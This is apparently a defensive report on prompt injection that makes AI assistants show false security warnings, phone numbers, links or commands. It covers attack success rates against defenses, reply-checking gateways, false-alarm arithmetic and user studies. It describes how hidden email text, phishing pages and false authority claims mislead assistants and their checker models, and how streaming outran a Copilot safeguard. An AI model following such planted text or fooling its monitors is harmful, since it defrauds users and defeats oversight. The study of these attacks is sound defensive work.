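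These figures measure different things and can't be ranked against each other, but they show which results involve the text of a reply.

| Defense | Success of adaptive attacks | What counted as success | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, or repeating the user's request | Above 95% | Tool calls | Nasr and colleagues |
| Three classifiers, including Google's Model Armor | Above 90% | Tool calls | Nasr and colleagues |
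| PIGuard, another classifier | 71% | Tool calls | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta SecAlign (training) | 96% | Tool calls | Nasr and colleagues |
| StruQ (training) | Every case tested | A chosen phrase in the reply | Nasr and colleagues |
| SecAlign (training), on two open models | 57% and 75% | Chosen text in the reply | Pandya and colleagues |
| Fable 5.1 with probes, coding | 12.80% | Agent actions | Anthropic |
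| Fable 5.1 with probes, operating a computer | 0.07% | Agent actions | Anthropic |

Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how a target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. This is reassuring for a company's private coding agent, but less so for a consumer email assistant, because a scammer can open an account with the same service, send it test messages until one produces the false warning, and only then write to strangers.

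### What the tests leave out for replies

The results for StruQ and SecAlign are the closest to Maya's case because an attack succeeded or failed based on what the model wrote. They show that an attacker can sometimes control a reply even when the model has been trained to resist. But the researchers tested older open models and mostly used short target phrases, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would add a convincing security warning to a summary.

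The newer and better figures mostly cover actions the model takes rather than what it tells the user. The public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe required a harmful action that left no clue in the final reply, whereas a telephone scam works only if the user sees the attacker's message. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card from April 2026 does not fill this gap, since VentureBeat reports that its prompt injection section covers only known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and other services.

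Some defenses also rely on tool calls to detect an attack. MELON, another system that Nasr and colleagues broke, runs the model once with the user's request and again with an unrelated one. If the same tool call appears both times, MELON treats the outside text as the cause. A false warning in a summary involves no tool call, so MELON would have nothing to compare even if the attacker did not try to evade it.

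Anthropic's browser test has a similar limitation. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and with the strongest protection, none did in 110 scenarios. That protection combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. If the attacker wanted only a phone number in the reply, the second classifier would have no tool call to block, so the probes and the model's training would have to stop the attack.

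## Checking the reply before the user sees it

A developer can have the gateway treat displaying a reply as an action that needs approval, like a payment. The model writes a draft, and the gateway controls what reaches the screen. The gateway can't control what the user does with their phone, but it can keep them from seeing an attacker's phone number in the reply.

### From draft to decision

Complete mediation applies to replies as it does to tool calls, so the gateway has to check notifications, spoken answers and images as well as text. It needs the draft reply, the user's request and the outside content that the model processed. It then checks the draft in four steps.

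1. Find everything in the draft that asks the user to act or gives them the means to do so, such as phone numbers, web addresses, commands, QR codes, requests for passwords and urgent account warnings.
2. Trace each item to its source. It may come from the user's request, from text the user can see in the email, from hidden text or from a verified company record. If it has no source, the model made it up.
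3. Apply the rule for that kind of item and that source.
4. Show the draft, alter it, hold it until someone confirms the item, or remove it.

Figueroa recommends a simpler filter that scans Gemini's output for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language, then flags or suppresses what it finds. He gives no results for it. Because the filter doesn't trace where a phone number came from, it would treat the number in a supplier's email signature the same way as an attacker's.

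Tracing is easy for items that the model has to copy exactly. Software can strip a phone number down to its digits and search each source for the same digits. A warning is harder to trace because the model may reword it, so the software has to compare meanings, usually with a second language model.

### The Gemini email, step by step

Nobody has reported running these checks on the Gemini email, but its published text makes the likely result fairly clear. In the first step, the software would find the false password warning and its phone number in the draft. In the second, it would search the visible email for the digits and not find them, because they occur only in the hidden passage.

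If a warning in the summary includes a phone number that the email's reader can't see, the gateway deletes the warning and shows the rest. There is no reason for an honest summary to include such a number.

Removing hidden text before the model runs would have the same effect, but the reply check becomes more useful if the attacker moves the passage into visible small print. The phone number then appears in visible text, so the decision depends on the rules for phone numbers and account warnings. The number isn't Google's, and Google doesn't report stolen passwords in email summaries. The gateway could leave out the number and replace the warning with a sentence saying that the message claims there is a problem with the account.

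### Rules for phone numbers and links

A company can keep a directory of verified phone numbers for its help desk, bank, airlines and other organizations its staff often call. If a draft presents a number as the help desk's and the directory has a different one, the gateway replaces it with the directory's number. A match confirms only that the number is a contact for that organization. The directory also works against the fraudulent airline numbers that Aurascape found.

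The directory can't come from an open web search. In *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) built two websites about an invented subject, an official site and a phishing site. Text on the phishing site described it as the only reliable source and warned readers against similar addresses. They tested Perplexity with eight underlying models. With every model, it treated the phishing site as authentic and attached warnings to the official site.

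The gateway should decide whether to show an unlisted phone number based on whose number it is supposed to be. It can show the number as the sender's own, but not as the number of Maya's bank. Removing every unlisted number would make summaries much less useful, because most numbers in business email belong to people who will never be in a directory, such as a supplier's new sales representative. The software must therefore identify the stated owner of each unlisted number, which is harder than comparing digits.

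Companies already have products that check links. Gemini checks web addresses against Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, and replaces unsafe ones with "suspicious link removed". The check could miss an address that the attacker has just registered, since it may not be on any list yet.

Microsoft has loosened its own source rule. Gandhi (2025) announced in *SafeLinks Protection for Links Generated by M365 Copilot Chat and Office Apps* that Copilot Chat would stop removing links that appear in the material it used for an answer. Instead, software checks a link's reputation when the user clicks it. This restores many useful links, but a link's presence in the email is now enough to get it displayed. The link in Permiso's false ChatGPT alert also came from the page the user had asked about, so a rule that only required links to have a source would have let it through.

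### Rules for warnings and commands

An email summarizer cannot detect whether someone has stolen Maya's password, but her employer's login system can, and it sends its own alerts. A developer can therefore bar summaries from issuing account warnings in the assistant's own voice. Maya loses little from this rule, because when her bank sends a genuine notice, the assistant can still tell her that the bank has written about her account and suggest that she open its app.

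The rule should depend on who is making the claim, not on security vocabulary. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of injection detectors, found that some gave near-certain injection scores to harmless text that contained security-related words but did not try to override instructions. A filter that did the same would interfere with much of an IT department's mail. An attacker can also avoid mentioning security. Marcia Hannon, who called the false airline number, wanted help with a flight connection, and a planted message about a schedule change would contain no account warning.

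In principle, a check could apply a simple rule to commands and show one only if the user asked for it. The hijacked summaries in CloudSEK's test would have failed this check because they contained commands when the user had asked only for a summary. *AgentWatcher* (2026), which monitors agents for prompt injection, uses a broader rule. It treats a response that performs tasks beyond the one the user set as a sign that the source contains an injected prompt. This rule would also catch false warnings, but it could flag unrequested advice that users are glad to have.

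### Testing a summary against its source

Some attacks alter facts in the reply without asking the user to do anything unusual. In Forcepoint's laboratory test of an email summarizer, hidden text changed the dates in the summary and raised an invoice amount more than fivefold. The gateway can catch such changes by checking every amount, date and name in the draft against the visible email. A second model can then judge whether the visible text supports each remaining claim.

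This check finds claims that the visible email does not support, but it can't find false claims in the visible email itself. If a fraudster's visible message gives a false bank account number, an accurate summary repeats it and passes. Omissions need a separate test, which checks whether the email's content appears in the summary. Forcepoint's altered summary also left out much of the original, and a reader can't tell from the summary that a sentence is missing.

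*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested AI summaries of security logs and found that omission was the main problem. Attackers write parts of these logs, since a server records the web addresses and usernames they try. Pandey and Bhujang added false closing tags and false verdicts to 120 malicious log entries and asked GPT-4o mini to summarize them. With no defense, 96% of the summaries omitted the attack, played it down or otherwise followed the planted text. None of them contained an explicit "benign" label, so a filter that searched for one would have found nothing.

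They also tried confining the output to fixed templates, a strict use of the restricted output types described earlier. The success rate of the same attack fell to 38%. Fixed templates protect well against telephone scams, because an attacker can't put a phone number in the summary, but much less well against false reassurance, because the model still sometimes selected a reassuring template for a real attack. Removing suspicious phrases from the logs beforehand lowered the success rate to 27%, although the difference between the two defenses is close to the study's margin of error.

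### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose an email provider's assistant writes 1,000,000 summaries, and attackers have successfully planted text in 100 of them. A filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the honest summaries. It produces

100 × 0.95 = 95 real alerts

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alerts

The total is 10,094, and fewer than one alert in 100 is real. In general, if π is the share of summaries with planted text, t the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of honest summaries it flags, the share of alerts that are real is

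πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm in roughly 10,500 legitimate summaries. Improving the detection rate t hardly helps, because a filter that caught all 100 attacks would still produce the same 9,999 false alerts.

Narrower rules reduce f. Suppose that 70 of the 100 planted summaries contain an account warning with a phone number, and the other 30 use links or commands. Suppose also that 10% of honest summaries contain a phone number, that 0.1% contain one beside an account warning, and that a verified directory lists 90% of the numbers beside those warnings.

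| What the rule flags | Planted summaries flagged | Honest summaries flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything a general filter finds suspicious | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Any phone number | 70 | 99,990 | 0.07% |
| A phone number beside an account warning | 70 | About 1,000 | 6.5% |
| The same, if the number is not in the directory | 70 | About 100 | 41% |

The last rule misses all 30 attacks that use links or commands, so the developer needs similar rules for those. If each of three rules wrongly flagged 100 honest summaries, the total would be at most 400 alerts, still far fewer than 10,094. But these rules work only while attackers keep writing account warnings. A general filter is more likely to catch a new story, such as one about a missed delivery.

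The number of false alarms a company can accept depends on what happens after each one. If a reviewer spent two minutes on every alert, the general filter would create about 336 hours of work and the narrowest rule would create less than six. Users won't wait for a reviewer before getting a summary, so most decisions have to be automatic. If one phone number is removed from a harmless summary, the user can open the email in a few seconds to find it. Replacing the whole summary with a security notice is more disruptive, and after 9,999 unnecessary notices, people would learn to ignore the real ones.

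### False alarms in published tests

Published tests of detectors usually contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors rated a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless session about 88% of the time. But when they recalculated its results with attacks in only 2% of sessions, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

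That 2% is 200 times the rate in the email example. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks also moved the proportion of alerts that were real between 3.9% and 11.7%. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on records of tool calls, so their study is evidence about the arithmetic, not about how well anyone can detect a false warning in a summary.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about acceptable error rates. *PromptShield* (2025) judged PromptGuard, a popular detector, unfit for most uses because it wrongly blocked 3% of harmless requests. PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks at its standard setting. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports how many attacks each detector catches when it flags only 1% of harmless text. It also notes that choosing the threshold on the same harmless text used for scoring makes a detector look better than it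 would in use, since a company has to set the threshold in advance.

Searches of the live web for injections return many false matches. Only 43% of the phrase matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in the public crawl were real injections. Google's scan also returned false matches, partly because research papers quote injections to discuss them. A reply filter would have the same problem whenever someone asked for a summary of a security newsletter. A summary that accurately quotes the false Gemini warning contains the warning and the phone number, but the gateway should let it through because the summary attributes both to the attacker.

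### Reply filters that researchers have measured

Luo and colleagues ran the closest test to a working reply filter. They tried two defenses on 70 replies from seven AI search products, all of them replies that directly cited a malicious website. A language model with detailed instructions for finding risks left 64 of the replies at high risk. When a model used those instructions together with a separate detector that scores web addresses on 16 features, such as their length, 12 replies remained at high risk.

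In one case, the language model missed a malicious download site for the messaging app LINE, but the address detector flagged it, and the final reply recommended the official app stores instead. This suggests that a narrow check on web addresses adds a lot to a general judgment about the text. But the researchers counted a reply as improved when the defense identified its risk and added a warning, so an improved reply could still show the dangerous link, and the benefit would then depend on whether users heed the warning.

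The second defense missed 14 risky links and wrongly flagged 368 harmless ones, out of 1,069 links. Luo and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as 34%, but they divide by all the links, including the risky ones, so the share of harmless links flagged was higher. A search engine that flagged more than a third of harmless links would lose users.

In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025) tested a reply check as the last of three layers of defense. The check compares the reply's length, tone and content with what the question would normally produce, and uses a small trained model to detect signs that the assistant has followed someone else's instructions. Across seven models and 847 attack cases, the first two layers cut the attacks' success rate from 73.2% to 23.4%. The reply check stopped roughly 60% of the remaining attacks, which brought the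 rate down to 8.7%.

The complete system wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless material, or about 57,000 false alarms per million harmless summaries. Adding the reply check lowered the rate from 6.4%, because an ordinary reply could clear a document that the first layer had marked as suspicious. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, are several generations old, and the attackers didn't adapt to the defense. None of the five attack categories is specific to telling a user to call a number or run a command.

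No published study measures how often a verified phone directory, a ban on account warnings or a rule about unrequested commands would stop these attacks, or how many legitimate summaries they would damage. Nor has any published study measured this for checking an email summary's claims against the visible message to catch planted text. A provider could test all four fairly easily by running them silently on ordinary summaries and on summaries in which its own testers had planted phone numbers.

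### New wording and longer conversations

The 95% catch rate in the example assumes that attackers keep using methods the filter has learned to recognize. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors on types of attack that were new to them. Two production detectors missed 53% to 68% of the attacks that went on to succeed, often scoring them as almost certainly safe. At those rates, the filter in the example would catch only 32 to 47 of the 100 planted summaries and still raise about 9,999 false alarms.

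An attacker can also spread the instruction over a conversation. In the calendar attack by Nassi and colleagues, Gemini recommended an investment only after the user said thank you. A gateway that compared this reply with just the latest message would not find the source of the link in it. The gateway has to keep all outside content from the conversation and search that too.

Planted text could also get around the rule about commands by making the assistant end a summary with an offer to fix a slow computer. If Maya says yes, the gateway allows a command because she has now asked for one. To prevent this, the developer would have to trace her request too, and treat it as untrusted when it answers an offer that came from an outsider's text.

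### Images, speech and streamed text

A filter that checks only text can't detect where a QR code leads. In Permiso's ChatGPT test, the draft reply contained the address of an image on an ordinary Amazon storage server, and the QR code's destination was encoded in the image. The gateway can decode the image before showing it or, more simply, refuse to load external images, as Gemini does. Software needs to check a spoken reply before playing any of it, because it can't retract a number the user has already heard. This is straightforward if the assistant converts written text to speech. If a model produces audio directly, the check would need a transcript, and the user would have to wait for it.

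Many assistants display a reply while the model is still writing it. In June 2026, Varonis, a data security company, showed how this defeated a safeguard in Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot wrote an image tag into its reply, and the browser immediately requested the image, which sent data to the attacker's server. The safeguard converted the tag into harmless text only when the reply was complete, after the browser had sent the request. Similarly, a false phone number could stay on the screen for several seconds before a check of the finished reply removed it, long enough for the user to start dialing.

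A check that depends on the reply's words can't run until the model has written them, so *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of injection detectors, limits such checks to monitoring and delayed intervention. The delay comes mostly from holding back the text. Ramakrishnan and Balaji's check took 45 milliseconds, while GPT-4 took an average of 3.2 seconds to write a reply. Users accustomed to reading replies as they are written would notice the wait. The gateway could release one sentence at a time, but it would have to hold any warning in the reply until it knew whether the next sentence contained a phone number.

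### When the checking model is also a target

If the gateway uses a language model to judge the draft, that model processes the attacker's words too. An attacker might add that the IT department has verified the number, hoping to mislead both the checker and Maya. Pandey and Bhujang tested a similar situation by asking GPT-4o mini to label log entries that attackers had partly written. False claims of authority, such as a note from a supposed security administrator, made it label 68% of malicious entries as benign. Telling the model that the log fields were untrusted data cut this to 15%.

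Limiting the model to a few permitted labels didn't help further. The rate was 33%, apparently because the false claim had influenced the model's judgment before it chose a label. A checker limited to "safe" or "unsafe" can therefore still be wrong. These results come from one small, older model, and newer ones may do much better. A false claim can't influence ordinary code that compares digits with a directory, so a developer should use code wherever an exact comparison is enough and keep the language model for questions of meaning.

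### When a command is the right answer

People who ask how to free disk space or install a program often need a command, so the gateway has to examine each command instead of banning them all. Luo and colleagues recount the case of a developer who asked ChatGPT's search feature for code and lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after using it. The code sent his private key, which controls a cryptocurrency wallet, to a fake website, and that site's address was the harmful part of the code.

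*Scam2Prompt* (2025), a study of scam addresses in code written by language models, tested a check in which the model had to search the web for each address it planned to use and refuse if the address looked unsafe. The share of answers with malicious code fell from 50.04% to 29.41%. In many of the failures, the search found nothing clearly identifying the site as a scam, or the model used the address even though the search had returned nothing about it.

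A stricter gateway could hold any command that contains an encoded address or downloads a script and immediately runs it. The command that installed AMOS on the Mac in the Huntress case had both features. But plenty of legitimate software also installs with a download-and-run command, so the gateway would need a list of the commands that trusted publishers recommend. Even then, the gateway would not have protected the victim unless OpenAI had also applied it to shared conversations, because the attacker was the user who asked ChatGPT for the guide and the victim read a published copy.

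## How people respond to a compromised assistant, and what labels and warnings change

When a false warning gets past the filters, the outcome depends on whether the reader follows its instructions. In the earlier formula for the number of victims, u stood for the share of readers who do. Nobody seems to have measured u for a planted security warning. The two closest experiments observed people whose assistant, without their knowledge, gave bad advice or produced corrupted work.

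### Bad advice on a new work laptop

*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the universities of Waterloo and Guelph in Canada. The researchers told 15 people, none of them security professionals, that they would be testing a new security chatbot. In the cover story, an employer had sent each participant an unconfigured laptop and a chatbot to advise them. Each person had to choose a password and set up antivirus software, the firewall, disk encryption and the automatic screen lock. Participants worked in a real copy of Windows, so the researchers could compare what they did with what the chatbot had recommended.

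For the first three tasks, the chatbot ran on a model trained to give sound advice. The researchers then switched to a model trained to give harmful advice and justify it. For example, it recommended passwords of three or four characters on the grounds that long ones were outdated. The order of the tasks varied, so each topic was used with both models.

In the study by Lit and colleagues, eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. None reported suspecting deception. The study also reports that 16 of 30 tasks were completed using the bad advice, but the participant counts imply at least 20, since eight people followed it twice and four followed it at least once. On either count, people followed the bad advice in more than half of the tasks.

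They did so even though most of them distrusted it. The table shows how many participants the researchers classified as trusting the bad chatbot on each task.

| Task | Bad advice | Trusted | Distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Use three or four characters or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
| Firewall | Open two ports to incoming traffic | 3 | 3 |
| Antivirus | Run more than one program at once | 4 | 2 |
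| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Screen lock | Turn it off or set the longest delay | 1 | 5 |

One participant followed the firewall instructions with "little confidence in their correctness" because they had never configured a firewall. People who doubted the advice did not necessarily know what to do instead. They were more likely to reject advice that conflicted with something they already understood, such as the risk of leaving a screen unlocked. Advice to run two antivirus programs was more persuasive because it sounds like extra protection.

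Accurate directions also made the chatbot more credible. One participant refused to disable the screen lock but rated the chatbot higher than before, apparently because it had correctly described where to find the setting. Similarly, Maya can see that the assistant has summarized her email correctly, so she may be more likely to believe the false warning planted below the summary.

Fifteen people are too few to estimate u, and the setting probably made them more compliant than they would be in ordinary use. They couldn't look anything up online, knew researchers were watching, had been instructed to consult the chatbot, and were using a computer that wasn't theirs. They had also asked for the advice, whereas Maya never asks about her password. An unexpected warning might make her more suspicious, or its urgency might leave her less time to think.

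### What people noticed in HAT-Lab

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, ran a much larger experiment on HAT-Lab, a platform they built to simulate work with AI agents. Each of 303 participants completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or comparing taxi fares. An attack corrupted the agent in every task. Participants saw one of three kinds of warning. The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output.

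| Warning | How it appeared | Noticed something |
|---|---|---|
| One-time disclaimer | A notice at the start of the experiment | 8.6% |
| Constant reminder | An icon and short warning with every reply | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | A box that stopped the work until the user acknowledged it | 25.0% |

These figures include people who answered "unsure". Only 2.7% of people who got the disclaimer, and apparently 17.2% of those who got the alert, could correctly describe the attack. The disclaimer did so little partly because only 24% of the people who got it noticed it.

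The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so the problem had to be identified first. A real product would need a detector to do this, and the detector would have the misses and false alarms described earlier. Even though the alert appeared at the right moment, people reported nothing unusual three-quarters of the time.

The alert helped most when the output was easy to check. When people saw the alert instead of the disclaimer, the share who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter with an odd spelling, but only from 9.3% to 15% for a hijacked email assistant. A telephone number is hard to check because the digits don't show who will answer. An alert that only told Maya to be careful would leave her with the same number and no easy way to test it.

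### The group sizes behind the percentages

Li and colleagues describe three groups of 101, 103 and 99 people in their method, but their results tables list 183, 60 and 60. Readers can use the reported overall noticing rate of 14.1% to check which sizes produced the percentages.

(183 × 8.6% + 60 × 20.0% + 60 × 25.0%) / 303 ≈ 14.1%

(101 × 8.6% + 103 × 20.0% + 99 × 25.0%) / 303 ≈ 17.8%

The percentages are therefore almost certainly based on the unequal groups. With 60 people in each of the smaller groups, the five-point difference between the reminder and the alert could easily be due to chance. The evidence that both work better than the disclaimer is stronger, although such uneven groups are surprising in a study that reports balanced random assignment.

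The rates also seem to be shares of tasks, although Li and colleagues define them as shares of participants. Elsewhere they count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack. That figure is compatible with the 14.1% rate if the rate is a share of tasks, since each participant did three.

HAT-Lab measured whether people noticed an attack, but not whether they followed its instructions. People can notice a problem and still follow bad advice, as the Waterloo and Guelph participants did, or miss an attack and still not act on the result. Most of the scenarios also corrupted the agent's own work, for instance by making it leak private details in an email, and none told the user to call a phone number.

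The closest example to a user carrying out an attacker's instructions is a programming task. The agent consulted a developer guide containing the attackers' text, which made it recommend a malicious software package with a name similar to a legitimate one. A programmer who followed the recommendation would install the attackers' code. Technical professionals noticed something unusual in 0.0% of these cases and other participants in 8.1%, but the researchers don't report how many people would have installed the package.

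### Why technical knowledge did not help

Technical professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than other participants under all three warnings: 6.8% versus 9.6% with the disclaimer, 18.4% versus 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% versus 26.5% with the alert. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox", but they give no significance test, and some of the groups had only 20 to 40 people. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the professionals did worse, though they are good evidence that they did no better.

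Their explanation is that experts judge the quality of the work and assume the agent produced it honestly. In the package task, a programmer can see that the installation steps look right, but programming skill doesn't reveal where the package's name came from, which is the problem. Similarly, a senior engineer at Maya's company would know more about passwords than she does but could not tell from the number in the false warning who owned it.

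An older experiment gives little support for the idea that security training is more useful than general technical knowledge. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a model to suggest insecure code and gave professional developers coding tools that used it. In an encryption task, none of the eight security specialists who used these tools chose a secure key, compared with two of the twelve other developers.

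### Why delegation lowers suspicion

According to Li and colleagues, people wonder whether an unexpected email is safe, but someone who has given an agent a job is more likely to wonder whether the job is done.

Participants' comments fit this account. One said they had missed the risk alerts because they were concentrating on the task. Another checked the first few results, found them correct and trusted the rest. A teacher who used to check AI output two or three times decided during the experiment that this was no longer necessary. People who saw the stronger warnings but missed the attack often trusted agents more afterwards, and some described the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

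The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because nobody did the same tasks without an agent. Li and colleagues also argue that people recognize risky tasks without acting more carefully. Their evidence is that participants rated the medical task as the most serious but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. But the sample questionnaire tells participants about the manipulation before asking how serious it is. Ratings collected that way show what people think once they know about an attack, so they can't establish that people recognized the risk while working.

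### Programmers who used planted code

Studies of programmers come closer to showing how people act on an assistant's output, because the participants put that output into their own programs. Oh and colleagues divided 30 developers into three groups of ten. One group asked a ChatGPT-like tool for whole blocks of code, another used a tool that completed code as they typed, and the third had no AI tool. Depending on the task, 70% to 90% of the developers who received whole blocks accepted code with a planted weakness, compared with 30% to 40% of those who used the completion tool.

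The developers with the completion tool usually started by searching the web. By the time the tool made a suggestion, they often knew what they wanted to write and ignored the suggestion. The other developers started with the assistant's answer and mainly checked whether the code ran, which it did. A fraudulent support number also seems to work, because a polite person answers the phone. Someone who already has the airline's number from a ticket is better protected, as long as that number works.

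*Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study in which most people using newer models still missed flaws caused by a compromised assistant. The 21 participants, mostly graduate students with security training, were asked to write programs with ChatGPT. The researchers had altered the account's standing instructions for eight of them and used a malicious browser extension for the other 13. Seven of the eight and ten of the 13 missed the resulting flaws. One person noticed that the pasted code looked wrong but assumed it was left over from an earlier participant.

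Participants who more often considered that an assistant's output might be malicious missed fewer flaws, while those who more often considered that it might be inaccurate did no better. With 21 participants, this is only weak evidence, but it casts doubt on whether the usual notice that an assistant can make mistakes helps, since it warns people about errors and doesn't mention attackers.

These flaws were hidden in code that the participants had asked for, so they were probably harder to spot than an instruction to call a stranger. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested reliance on bad answers more broadly. Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an advisor, which in some conditions always argued for the wrong answer. The always-wrong assistant persuaded participants 21% of the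 time when they learned the correct answer after each discussion, and 48% of the time when they didn't.

Maya gets no such feedback until the attacker has used her code. But the experiment's questions were difficult, and participants had little to lose by changing an answer. Conversations also persuaded people much more than a fixed statement of the answer did, so a single planted sentence may be less effective than these figures suggest.

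### A display that exposes manipulation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026) tested a chat window designed to help people resist a manipulative assistant. The assistant, built for the study, gave advice while secretly pursuing a harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions. Of the 488 participants, 250 used an ordinary chat window and 238 used one with a set of disclosures called DISARM.

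After the agent's third reply, DISARM displayed a warning in the middle of the screen that the chatbot could be manipulative, then gave a short tour of its features. Small tags under the replies then labeled the agent's pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. When the user clicked a reply, DISARM highlighted the manipulative phrase and explained the tactic and the agent's possible motive. A summary of the whole conversation stayed collapsed in a corner until the user opened it.

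Participants rated how true a relevant statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points toward the agent's goal with the ordinary window and 3.3 points with DISARM, a 78% reduction. Participants with DISARM also rated the agent's intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for those with the ordinary window. DISARM had a smaller effect on whether participants planned to follow the advice. The study measured only beliefs and stated plans, not what people did.

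Before writing each reply, the agent recorded which tactic it would use, and DISARM's display used that record, so it didn't have to detect the manipulation. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers barely agreed with those of two human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. An attacker who plants text in an email leaves no such record. Tags for emotional pressure would also appear on many honest messages, including a bank's genuine fraud alert.

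A hurried user would see the central notice because it blocks the conversation. But Maya's false warning appears in the first reply, and DISARM's notice doesn't appear until the third. Showing the notice at the start of every conversation would make it more like the one-time disclaimer in HAT-Lab, which most people missed. The tags are less intrusive. In an earlier trial, the 12 participants paid most attention to tags directly below the messages and rarely used a detailed side panel.

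### Source labels

A source label marks where part of a reply came from. For a phone number, at least, software can find the source by tracing the digits, which doesn't require the kind of judgment that the DISARM researchers' classifier failed at. The label on Maya's false help desk number might read "From an email sent from outside your company. Not in the company directory."

Software other than the model has to write the label. If the model wrote it, an attacker could plant text instructing the model to add that the IT department had verified the number. The label also shouldn't rely on the name the sender chose, since a fraudster can choose "IT Help Desk".

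If everything had a label, users would soon stop noticing the labels. Almost every sentence in an email summary comes from an outsider, and a tracking system such as FIDES would mark the entire summary as untrusted. A designer could show labels only beside things the user might act on, mainly phone numbers, links and commands. Maya has to look at a number to dial it, so she would probably see a short label on the same line even in a hurry. She would be much less likely to read a list of sources at the end.

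Users may see a label without understanding it. The ten sources that Google's AI Overview cited for a fraudulent airline number probably made the number look better supported. People may also assume that the software has approved any number without a warning label. Trust increased among HAT-Lab participants who missed attacks, which suggests that this risk is real, though nobody in that study saw source labels.

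Lit and colleagues recommend that company chatbots cite sources by default, preferably policy documents on the company's own server. They didn't test this, and they note that an attacker might replace the citations with links to phishing pages. A citation to a genuine policy would help an employee who opened it. The participant who followed firewall instructions without believing them might have opened it, but a person responding to an urgent warning might not.

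### Separating quoted material

The display can also put a frame around everything that comes from an outsider. This would counter the trust transfer described earlier by attributing the sender's claims to the sender. Willison's two-model design makes the boundary easy to find, because the controller can frame exactly the summary it inserts. If the planted instruction added a password warning to the summary, the warning would appear inside the frame.

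The software would need to show the framed material as plain text, without headings, images or live links. Otherwise an attacker could fake the end of the frame and put the warning below it, where it would look like the assistant's own words. In the ChatGPT demonstration, an outsider used ordinary formatting to produce unlabelled links and a QR code.

Unlike a citation, a frame is visible without a click, but its meaning is less obvious. The assistant wrote the summary inside the frame, so Maya might read the warning as the assistant's comment on the email. Labeling the frame "This sender says" would be clearer than "Summary", but researchers would have to test whether people in a hurry read the label. A spoken assistant would need an audible equivalent, such as a different voice for outside material.

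Lit and colleagues suggest a different separation, with advice in one box and step-by-step directions in another, so that accurate directions no longer make bad advice more convincing. The idea is sensible given what they observed, but they didn't test it either. In their scenario the model itself is compromised, so another component would have to decide which box each sentence belongs in.

### A part of the screen the model cannot use

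Operating systems have long faced a similar problem with fake login screens. One defense is a trusted path, a connection between the user and the protected part of the system that ordinary programs can't intercept or imitate. On many company computers running Windows, for example, the user presses Ctrl+Alt+Delete before entering a password. Windows handles that combination itself, so a program showing a fake login screen can't respond to it.

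A company could reserve a strip of its assistant's window for messages from its account system and keep all model output out of it. Genuine password warnings would appear only there. Similarly, an operating system can show its own warning when someone pastes a command, whatever the assistant has told them.

The strip prevents an attacker from writing in the reserved area, but the attacker can still put a false warning in the reply. To recognize it as false, Maya would have to remember that real warnings appear in the strip and notice that the strip is empty, which is a lot to expect of someone who thinks she is about to lose access to her account. If the window displayed images from outside, the attacker could also include a picture of the strip.

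Ctrl+Alt+Delete avoids this difficulty because the user begins with it every time and doesn't have to notice that something is missing. A reserved strip could work similarly if it had a permanent button that called the help desk at the number in the company directory. A false warning might still alarm Maya, but pressing the button would be quicker than dialing the number in the reply, and it would connect her to her real help desk even if she hadn't recognized the attack. The button wouldn't cover an airline or bank missing from the directory. The attacker could also claim that the button was out of order, though Maya could check by pressing it.

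## Checks at the point where the user acts

A person who believes a false warning usually has to use another system before harm occurs. A pasted command runs in a terminal, a stolen password works only on a login page, and money moves through a bank or card company. Each system can block the action or require the user to confirm it, even if it has no record that an assistant suggested it. These checks also protect people who got the same instruction from a web page or a stranger on the phone.

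### Apple's checks on pasted commands

On March 24, 2026, Apple released macOS 26.4 with three protections against commands and scripts that scammers persuade people to run. Apple's *Terminal and script protections* describes them as layers that work independently.

The paste warning appears in Apple's Terminal app when someone pastes text and all of these conditions hold:

- The text came from a listed app, such as a web browser, Mail, Messages or Preview.
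- The user has not opened Terminal for more than 30 days.
- The Mac has no common developer tools, such as Apple's Xcode.

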